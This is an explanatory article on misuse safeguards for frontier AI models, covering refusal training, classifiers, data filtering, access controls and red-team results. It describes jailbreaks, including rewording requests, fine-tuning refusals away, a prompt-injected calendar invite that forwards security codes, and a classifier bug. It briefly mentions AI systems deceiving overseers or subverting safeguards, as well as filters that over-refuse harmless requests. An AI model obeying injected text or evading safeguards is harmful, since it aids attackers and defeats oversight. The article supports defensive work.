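# Misuse safeguards on frontier AI systems: what they are and why developers use them

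## Frontier models, misuse and elicitation

Misuse safeguards are technical measures that AI developers use to stop people from obtaining harmful information or actions from their most capable models. This definition follows *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safeguard can be built into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, or it can be a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Developers adopted safeguards because their models became good at things, such as laboratory biology and computer programming, that a small number of people would like to use for violence or crime.

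A frontier model is one at or near the current limit of what AI can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of companies and research institutes, defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. This makes sense because size has become a less reliable guide to ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains came increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The frontier also depends on the tools a model can use, since a model with a web browser and a laboratory's design software can do things that the same model could not do as a plain chatbot.

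### What a trained model holds

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever its output is wrong. These strengths are called weights, or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them effectively has a copy of the model. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model usable. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the main part of post-training at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

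A model trained on a large share of the internet learns organic chemistry along with cookery, because nobody selects what it learns fact by fact. The same skill can find bugs in a shopping website's code and in a hospital's. Developers do filter dangerous material out of the training data, but removing all biology would make the model useless to biologists. Removing a capability after training is also difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, reported that complete removal had proved technically elusive and might damage useful abilities too much to be practical. Post-training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves what it has learned in place. The best evidence for this is that people who retrain a downloaded model can undo its training to refuse and then use its old abilities.

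A model therefore ends up with more knowledge and skill than its developer wants every user to draw on. To find out how much more, the developer tests the model without its safeguards. In the procedure Shah and colleagues describe, the developer's own staff try to misuse the model on a harmless stand-in for the real task. If this shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, the developer can leave the safeguards off. Otherwise, the staff try again with the safeguards on and see how far they get. A failed attempt is limited evidence of safety, because a determined outsider might put in far more effort than the company's testers did.

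### Hosted and open-weight models

How firmly a safeguard stays in place depends on who holds the model's weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and every request passes through the developer's servers. Users reach the model through an app or a program that calls it over the internet, and they receive only its answers. The developer can screen and record requests, close the account of someone who repeatedly makes prohibited ones, and fix a weakness for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine, where the developer can't see how the model is used.

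Bengio and colleagues rank models by how openly they are released, starting with those a company keeps entirely to itself. Hosted models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, are more open, and customers could also fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on their own examples). Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open still. The most open releases include the training data and code and have no restrictions on use.

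Open release lets outside researchers examine a model closely, speakers of a minority language adapt it, and businesses keep sensitive records on their own computers. But it also makes the safeguards optional. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that switching off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, took trivial effort. Release is also irreversible. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights would be just as free to remove its safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

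### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which doesn't require the use to go against the developer's intent.

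These definitions differ on a case that Anderljung and Hazell discuss, in which a government uses face recognition to persecute a minority. They count it as misuse. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it is not misuse if the company that built the system intended it for that purpose. The narrower definition suits the subject of safeguards better, because a developer who approves of a harm will not build safeguards against it. Neither definition settles what counts as harmful. Anderljung and Hazell admit that this depends on values, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

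A mistake is harm that nobody intended and that the system could not have predicted. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) running a power grid. It overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, and the power goes out. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make such mistakes much rarer.

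Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" to describe a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" in a broad technical sense, to mean that the cause of the bad output lies within the system or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it, rather than in some outside circumstance. For example, an assistant might give a confident answer that satisfies a human checker, even though information inside the model indicates that the answer is wrong. They worry most about a capable system that pursues a long-term aim of its own and deceives people to protect that aim.

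Misuse, misalignment and mistakes call for different defences because the adversary differs. In misuse, the adversary is a person, who can lie about their purpose and return under another name. In misalignment, it is the model itself, and in a mistake there is none. Solving one problem may not help with another. For example, a model that faithfully does whatever its user asks has no aims of its own, but would be an excellent tool for a criminal. Real incidents can also mix the categories, as when a misaligned system enlists a criminal to steal its weights, and some defences, such as monitoring, help against both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues also distinguish structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems when no single one is at fault.

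### Elicitation, uplift, dual use and jailbreaks

Elicitation means getting a model to produce information or take actions that it is capable of. A model asked how many days lie between two dates may answer wrongly, but the same model, with unchanged weights, gets the answer right when it is asked to go month by month or connected to a calendar program. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures elicitation by the improvement that comes from better prompts, tools and scaffolds (software around a model that lets it plan and act).

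A test run under one set of conditions can therefore miss what a model might do under better ones. AISI counts new elicitation methods among the outside developments that can give users new capabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that this has already happened in computer security, where outsiders with better scaffolds got some models to perform better than they had in pre-release tests.

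Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with what they could do without it. To see how it is measured, suppose 100 people who have never repaired a bicycle each get a broken one and internet access, and half of them also get a model. If 20 of the 50 without the model succeed and 30 of the 50 with it do, the model has raised the success rate from 40% to 60%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, describes the same design for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps with or without a model. The comparison matters because a model that states an alarming fact provides no uplift if a web search turns up the same fact in a minute. Researchers can't use the real task for legal and safety reasons, so they often substitute something like culturing low-risk bacteria, and it is debatable how well the results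 carry over.

Knowledge or help is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. An explanation of how a door lock works is useful to a locksmith, a tenant who has lost the key, and a burglar. The best-known AI case comes from drug discovery. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* recounts how researchers used a model of the kind that finds medicines to look for poisons instead, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates. Some were, by the model's predictions, deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

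A developer that blocks an entire dual-use subject also blocks the people who work on it for honest reasons. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Crude filters make it worse. For example, when Anderljung and Hazell wrote, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or operating a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, if a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss a detective novel without revealing the ending, a reader who words a question so that the chatbot names the murderer has jailbroken it. A jailbroken model may still give poor answers, so an attacker may need a jailbreak to get any answer and then skilled elicitation to get one that works.

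### The harms and the people behind them

Safeguards on frontier models mostly address biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AISI concentrates its misuse testing on the same areas because harm there could be particularly large. Shah and colleagues rank biology above chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because an infection can spread from person to person, defence is harder than attack, and the barrier to entry is comparatively low. They are concerned about cyberattacks because AI is especially strong in the digital world and can learn from the large amount of public writing on hacking. Developers also guard against fraud, faked sexual images and propaganda, which are far more familiar uses of AI, but a single successful misuse of this kind does less damage.

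Police intercept some attacks intended to cause mass harm, and the prospect of prison deters others. Shah and colleagues give several reasons why capable AI could weaken these protections. It could supply weapons expertise to many more people, help them avoid surveillance, and change the methods of attack faster than institutions adapt. It could also do work that once required accomplices, who might have gone to the police.

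Safeguards are meant to stop people ranging from a lone novice to those in a state weapons programme. Novices lack nearly everything they would need, so a model that explains and troubleshoots could in principle make a large difference. But advice does not supply equipment or regulated materials, and some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think these obstacles and the difficulty of the laboratory work remain serious. Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will manage severe risks, often single out people a step above the novice. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds.

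Criminal gangs have money and some skill, and they already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. A trained scientist needs less explanation than a novice and may want help with only one difficult step. A state programme has its own laboratories and specialists, so a model might save it time more than teach it anything new. It is also the most able to steal a model's weights or do without other people's models, and a safeguard that stops a novice may hardly delay it. Outsiders can't easily judge how much states gain from AI, because much of the relevant evidence is classified.

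Concern about misuse began with smaller harms, and early safeguards dealt largely with offensive text and images. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL-E 2. When Anderljung and Hazell surveyed the dangers of language models in early 2023, they wrote mainly about propaganda and phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Later that year Anthropic said it had begun to test whether its systems could help design biological weapons. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues still interpreted the early evidence as showing that existing models added little to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. By the end of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra safeguards against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that developers did so because they could not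 rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. By November 2026 the World Internet Conference ranked misuse and crime among the most pressing risks of frontier AI, with fraud and cyberattacks already doing real damage. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to set in advance the level of capability at which they would act. It was more guarded about catastrophe itself, and judged that the conditions that could cause one remained poorly understood.

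## What counts as a misuse safeguard

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, defines safeguards as "technical interventions implemented by frontier AI developers" whose purpose is "to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions" from AI systems. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* repeated this wording. Each part of the definition rules something out, which is useful because people in the field sometimes use "safeguard" for almost anything that makes AI safer.

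### The definition clause by clause

A technical measure acts on the model, or on the software and accounts through which people reach it. A usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, is not a technical measure and does not by itself stop someone who ignores it. But policies are a good source of aims for safeguards. AISI recommends that developers turn each prohibition into a requirement. For example, a ban on using the model to carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent this use. AISI also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions.

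AISI's definition also restricts safeguards to measures that frontier developers apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) adapts AISI's wording and adds downstream developers, companies that build products on someone else's model. Suppose a firm builds a chemistry tutor for schools on a hosted model and adds its own filter for questions about explosives. The filter is a safeguard under the Forum's definition but not under AISI's. The Forum's version is more sensible, because a pupil who gets past the model's own defences still has to get past the filter. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from a separate body with a similar name, also gives downstream companies a role in managing misuse. But it concentrates on the original developers, who know most about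 how the model works and control initial access to it.

The Forum also changed what "harmful" describes. AISI refers to harmful information or actions, while the Forum refers to information, actions or assistance "for harmful use cases". The Forum's wording covers dual-use material, which is much of what an attacker wants from a model. For example, microbiology textbooks explain how to grow bacteria, and the explanation is not harmful in itself. On a strict reading of AISI's wording, a measure that withheld it from a suspected poisoner would not be a safeguard. AISI is very unlikely to have intended this, since it also counts measures that block particular people from a system whatever they ask.

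The definitions also differ on how severe the harm must be. The Forum's paper covers only misuse on the scale of a biological weapon. The U.S. draft also covers sexual images of children and of real people who did not consent. AISI's definition sets no minimum, so filters against fraud and filters against nerve agents both qualify.

Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users, the people who give a system its instructions, from misusing it. The term excludes attacks by third parties. Davies (2025), in *Safeguards in 2025+*, described an assistant that checks its owner's calendar, reads an invitation that a stranger has tampered with, and then finds the owner's Facebook security codes and forwards them. In this case the user is the victim. Davies leads AISI's safeguards team, which also works on this problem, and AISI's *Our Research Agenda* uses "safeguards" alone for defences against both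 kinds of attack, so adding "misuse" narrows the term.

The last part of the definition covers information and actions. A plain chatbot can only give information, so its safeguards only have to keep certain text from the user, but agents can also act. Davies contrasted a request for bomb-making instructions with a task in which an agent had to find a forum selling stolen card details and identify a reliable seller, using mock websites. To refuse the bomb-making request, a model has to recognise one bad sentence, while the stolen-card task has many steps, some of which, such as running a web search, look like ordinary work.

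The verb "prevent" refers to a safeguard's purpose, not its effectiveness. The U.S. draft calls existing safeguards "often brittle". A filter that a determined person can get past is still a safeguard, though a weak one.

### System, access and maintenance safeguards

AISI sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards prevent an attacker who can already use the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop attackers from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other defences working as people discover new jailbreaks.

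Maintenance is easy to overlook because it may not block anything directly. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. The stored conversations help the company find new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and identify harmless requests that its classifiers flag by mistake.

AISI revised the list within weeks in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025), which divides system safeguards into those inside the model and those around it. The post also broadens access safeguards to include granting access as well as restricting it, for example by giving vetted users a less restricted or more advanced system. It also discusses what remains possible once a developer has released a model's weights.

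| Kind of safeguard | What it does | Example | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Changes how the model itself responds | Training it to refuse harmful requests | Much harder, since users can train the refusals away |
| System-level | Watches or filters what passes between user and model | A monitor that works in real time | Largely infeasible |
| Access | Decides who may use the system, or which version of it | Vetting of users and organisations | Largely infeasible |
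| Maintenance | Keeps the other safeguards effective | Quick repair of a newly found weakness | Largely infeasible |

The Forum instead classifies safeguards by function, which separates two approaches that AISI groups together as "model-level". A developer can try to keep a model from having a dangerous ability, which the Forum calls capability limitation. Or it can leave the ability in place and train the model not to use it for harmful requests, which the Forum calls behavioural alignment. The distinction matters when someone gets past the refusals, because a model trained only to refuse still has the ability.

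In July 2025 the Forum found that the safety frameworks of all its member companies included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Only some of the frameworks mentioned filtering training data, and the Forum still listed identity checks as experimental or proposed.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's release of a single model under two names in June 2026 clearly illustrates what safeguards do. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to the public and, in collaboration with the US government, released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the underlying model was the same. According to Anthropic, the safeguards distinguished the two, which is why it gave them different names.

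Fable 5 ran with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The system told the user when this happened. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic charged the same price for both models.

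Safeguards can make the abilities users get from a model very different from the abilities the model has. In tests of hacking ability, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, and the classifiers stopped it from making any progress on the tasks. The testers were not trying to evade the classifiers, so the result doesn't show how hard the classifiers are to evade.

Anthropic could also lift the safeguards separately for each subject. It gave the cyberdefenders a version without the cyber safeguards, and it planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. Whether a model is safe to release therefore depends on which safeguards it has and who will use it.

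### Measures that safeguards rely on or resemble

The same release illustrates the difference between safeguards and alignment training, the part of training that gives a model its general dispositions, such as honesty. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, including deception, and found a low level, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the same underlying model and differed in its safeguards, so Anthropic expected its level of misaligned behaviour to be similar.

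Misuse safeguards overlap with alignment training. Anthropic's test counted cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, and the Forum places refusal training under behavioural alignment. Training a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent is both alignment training and a safeguard. Some alignment training, such as training a model not to deceive its developer, is not a misuse safeguard because no user is trying to obtain anything harmful. AISI warns that misuse safeguards are not designed to withstand a misaligned AI that deliberately subverts them. It assigns that problem to AI control, a separate field that tests safety measures on the assumption that the model may be working against them.

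Security against theft is separate from misuse safeguards, and both AISI and Davies set it aside. The safeguards on a hosted model depend on this security, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards, just as the user of an open-weight model can. Preventing theft takes physical and computer security, and the developer may not be able to provide all of it alone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes protecting models from unauthorised access a separate objective and assigns part of the work to the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights.

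Evaluations of a model's capabilities are harder to place, because a recent account includes them. In *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, Isabella Duan and colleagues mapped five current practices. They put data filtering and post-training techniques at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and pre-deployment evaluations at the governance level. Their reason is that evaluations inform the conditions of release and the design of the other measures, and help refine those measures afterwards.

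This justifies discussing evaluations alongside safeguards, but not calling them safeguards. If a developer discovers that its model can help someone make a toxin and does nothing, its users are as able to make the toxin as before. The U.S. draft has separate objectives for measuring the risk of misuse and for reducing it. This separation also makes it easier to notice when a company has tested its model thoroughly but done little to prevent misuse.

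Bengio and colleagues use "technical safeguards" even more broadly, to include measures against malfunctions and tools that trace where content came from or detect that an AI made it. Such a tool might help a newspaper reject a faked photograph, but it does not stop anyone from making one, so it falls outside AISI's definition.

Finally, some protections work outside AI altogether. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. The Forum calls this a societal safeguard. In July 2025 it noted that no law required such screening and that some suppliers did not screen their orders. AI developers can help by sharing what they know about attempted misuse or by building better screening software, but the DNA company decides whether to fill the order. Screening also has the advantage of working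 whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot or a journal article, so it would be misleading to credit this protection to the developer of any one model.

### Hard cases

In most doubtful cases, a measure counts as a misuse safeguard if it limits what a user can get from the system and the developer applies it to stop misuse.

Researchers describe filtering the training data, so that a dangerous capability never forms, as a safeguard, though it is the most awkward case for AISI's wording. If the filter works, there is nothing to elicit, and a strict reader might say that the developer has simply built a less capable model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which several AISI researchers co-wrote, presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. In October 2026, AISI's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, announced a study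 of filtering "as a safeguard" for open-weight models of proteins. The study found filtering effective and selective, though not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

The researchers are right to call data filtering a safeguard, because it keeps users from getting harmful information and the developer does it for that reason. A developer that drops the same documents because they are badly written has not applied a safeguard, even if the effect is the same.

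Counting the filtering of training data as a safeguard complicates testing. A developer can switch a classifier off and compare the model with and without it, but testing a filter properly requires training a second model on the unfiltered data. For the same reason, exempting trusted users is harder. Anthropic planned to remove its classifiers for trusted biologists, but a developer can't simply restore knowledge that was filtered out.

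An identity check is an access safeguard if the system gives certain capabilities only to people who have proved who they are. Looking at someone's passport is clerical work, but the safeguard is still technical because the system acts on the result. The check keeps some people out and may deter others, who know that the developer can connect their requests to their names. The Frontier Model Forum points out drawbacks, including a loss of privacy, the exclusion of honest people who want to stay anonymous, and the risk that attackers will use stolen identities. A check that a company makes only to collect payment is not a safeguard, although the records might later help an investigator.

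The Forum also lists blocking users in countries under international sanctions. This can protect against misuse when a government is suspected of pursuing biological weapons. But governments impose sanctions for many reasons, and the Forum admits that the lists don't match the threats very well. When a company blocks a country only to comply with trade law, any protection against misuse is a side effect.

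Closing an account after the system has given a harmful answer comes too late to prevent that answer, but it can stop the person from getting more. If an attack takes a hundred exchanges with a model and the developer closes the account after ten, the attacker loses the other ninety, at least until they open another account. A ban is therefore an access safeguard, though it is useless where a single answer is enough to do the harm. Repairing the weakness that let the answer through is maintenance. Reporting the person to the police is neither an access safeguard nor maintenance, because it acts on the person and leaves the system as it was.

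Bans and other responses to detected misuse count as safeguards under AISI's definition, which has no time limit. The U.S. draft puts these responses under a different objective from measures taken before release, but the division is one of timing. Davies thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and more feasible to make persistent malicious access harder by finding successful jailbreaks and fixing the weakness quickly. If Davies is right, a definition that excluded anything done after the first harmful answer would leave out some of the most practical measures.

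A fallback to a weaker model can count as a misuse safeguard even though the user still gets an answer. AISI's definition requires that the user not obtain harmful information or actions, but it doesn't require a refusal. A weaker model's answer can meet that condition if the model is weak enough. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. The safeguard therefore consists of both the classifier and the gap in capability between the two models. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a model as capable as Fable 5 and gave it no safeguards of its own, the classifier would still flag requests but wouldn't protect anyone. Sending easy questions to a cheaper model to save money uses similar routing but is not a safeguard.

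A harsher measure than a fallback, which the Forum lists as experimental, is for the system to secretly slow down or spoil its answers to a suspicious user. That would also be a safeguard, but a scientist flagged by mistake might rely on the spoiled answers, whereas a Fable 5 user at least knows that another model has replied.

The distillation classifier is the only case here that does not count as a misuse safeguard. Anthropic said it had identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It feared that copying Fable 5 would spread near-frontier capabilities, and that someone might release them without appropriate safeguards. Requests that appear to be part of such an attempt go to Opus 4.8, as do requests about hacking.

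The distillation classifier could be counted as a misuse safeguard because it works like the other classifiers and Anthropic gives a safety reason for it. It also fits the Forum's wording fairly well, since the copier wants ordinary answers for a use that Anthropic considers harmful. But the answers themselves may be harmless, such as the solution to an algebra problem. They lead to harm only if the copier trains a capable model on them and releases it without protection, and someone else then misuses it. Stealing the weights could lead to harm in the same way, and AISI leaves protection against theft out of its definition. To be consistent, the distillation classifier should be left out too, as a defence against copying. A company could also have a commercial reason to use one, since it would want to stop rivals from copying its product even if the copying put no one in danger.

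Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback covers all its classifiers, so it includes requests flagged as attempts to copy the model as well as those flagged for hacking, biology or chemistry. The word "distillation" can also cause confusion, because the Forum lists "model distillation" as an experimental safeguard. In that sense, the developer makes a specialised version of its own model, for instance one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. By the two questions above, that version would count as a safeguard for the same reasons as filtered training data.

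## How safeguards in and around the model work

Suppose a student asks a hosted model how manufacturers grow the virus for a flu vaccine. The question is innocent, but it goes through the same checks as a request from someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus. A classifier first scores the incoming text, and a high enough score keeps the model from answering. If the question passes, the model's training influences whether it answers fully, answers partly or refuses. While the answer appears, a classifier scores it piece by piece and can cut it off. Hours or days later, the developer may still examine the conversation, either by itself or alongside other conversations from the same account.

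Developers combine these measures because each sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and calls the combination defence in depth, meaning that an attacker has to defeat several imperfect safeguards instead of one. Developers can also filter the model's training data.

### Refusal training

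After pre-training, a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one in post-training, usually by combining several methods that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. An AI system guided by written principles can also make these comparisons, which saves much human labour.

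Refusal training works well against people who openly ask for something seriously harmful, but less well against people who try to get around it. The Forum notes that a model may comply with a request it would normally refuse if someone rewords it, and that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the training if users can fine-tune the model. Developers can train against each weakness they find, but the model may then refuse ordinary medical questions.

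In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how weak refusal training can be under attack. They assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at information about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training as its only protection, blocked 14% of them. The researchers had kept only attempts that worked on a model without such training, so the figure doesn't measure how Claude handled ordinary requests. It does explain why Anthropic also wanted safeguards around the model.

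### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If the model judges by apparent intent, users can influence its decision through their wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, illustrates this problem with two questions about setting off fireworks. Both were requests for the same technical details, but only one sounded malicious. OpenAI's o3 model refused that one and answered the other in full.

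Their alternative, safe completion, is to judge the answer instead. Training has two stages. In the first, the developers attach the written safety policy to a request, have a model reason about the policy and answer, and discard unsafe results. They then train the model on the same requests and answers with the policy removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

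In the second stage, the model earns a reward for each answer, *r = h × s*, where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how safe it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. To take invented scores, a detailed answer to a risky question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a general overview that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. Training therefore favours the overview. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The model may now outline the well-known methods of car thieves, for example, but it may not give instructions that would make a theft materially easier. If a user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should still refuse even a general question.

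Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful overall. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal acts, though the researchers thought the extra failures were probably minor. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found it more helpful than the refusal model in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

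The researchers also compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with the older o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among the answers that an automatic grader marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some of GPT-5's advantage probably came from the many other differences between the two models, because in the matched pair, safe completions made the biology answers more helpful without making unsafe ones less common. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, although its own method keeps the refusal and improves what accompanies it.

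### Filtering the training data

Filtering aims instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models were small by frontier standards, but training them from scratch let the researchers see the effect of leaving documents out.

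The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents in the main training set contained too few of them to matter and stayed in without further checks. For the rest, the researchers built a small classifier to distinguish worrying documents from harmless ones, such as news stories that mention pathogens. It used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, 8.42% of the main set. A milder filter used the classifier on data for the last phase of training and removed about half as many documents from that data as the strictest filter did.

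The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this material, but their general knowledge was unaffected. When the filtered models could not compare the options, they did no better than chance.

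The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained resistant, while methods applied after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text undid it.

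Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer. This matters for agents that can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage too. Adding circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text, but combining supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this did not work and often raised the filtered models' scores.

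The developer of a hosted model could train it without dual-use knowledge and give it access to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. This would make it easier to exempt legitimate biologists from the filter.

It is less clear how well filtering would work on a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may combine harmless facts into dangerous abilities, and a model that reasons better will probably work out more of the information that was filtered out. The test also measured factual recall, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

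### Building a classifier

The quickest way to build a classifier is to instruct an existing language model to label text as harmful or harmless. Running that model on every message is expensive, so developers often train a smaller one for the job. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, are a well-documented example.

The process starts with a constitution, a set of written rules about what the classifier should and should not flag. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones included high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the permitted categories, a classifier tends to flag too much harmless material.

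A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Other programs translate and reword these examples and turn some into jailbreak attempts, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers also added ordinary requests and answers collected from contractors. Because the examples come from the rules, a developer who learns of a new danger can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

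Training an input classifier is fairly simple because it receives the whole request before classifying it, but an output classifier has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it. Each answer in the output classifier's training data has a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After each token *t*, the classifier estimates *p*(*y* = 1 | first *t* tokens), the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, given the text so far. Training penalises the difference between this estimate and the label at every position. As training goes on, the penalty applies increasingly to the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate permanently stops the answer.

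### Threshold, safety margin and fallback

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. For example, Anthropic set up its first prototype to be as hard to beat as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single jailbreak got all ten answered with even half the detail of the unsafeguarded version. One seemed to, but it benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised a flag. The results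 were encouraging for classifiers, but the prototype refused almost half of all requests, so hardly anyone would have paid to use it.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. This version blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, most of which Claude's refusal training had failed to stop. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, they tested its robustness with an automated evaluation, and the red team had attacked only the prototype.

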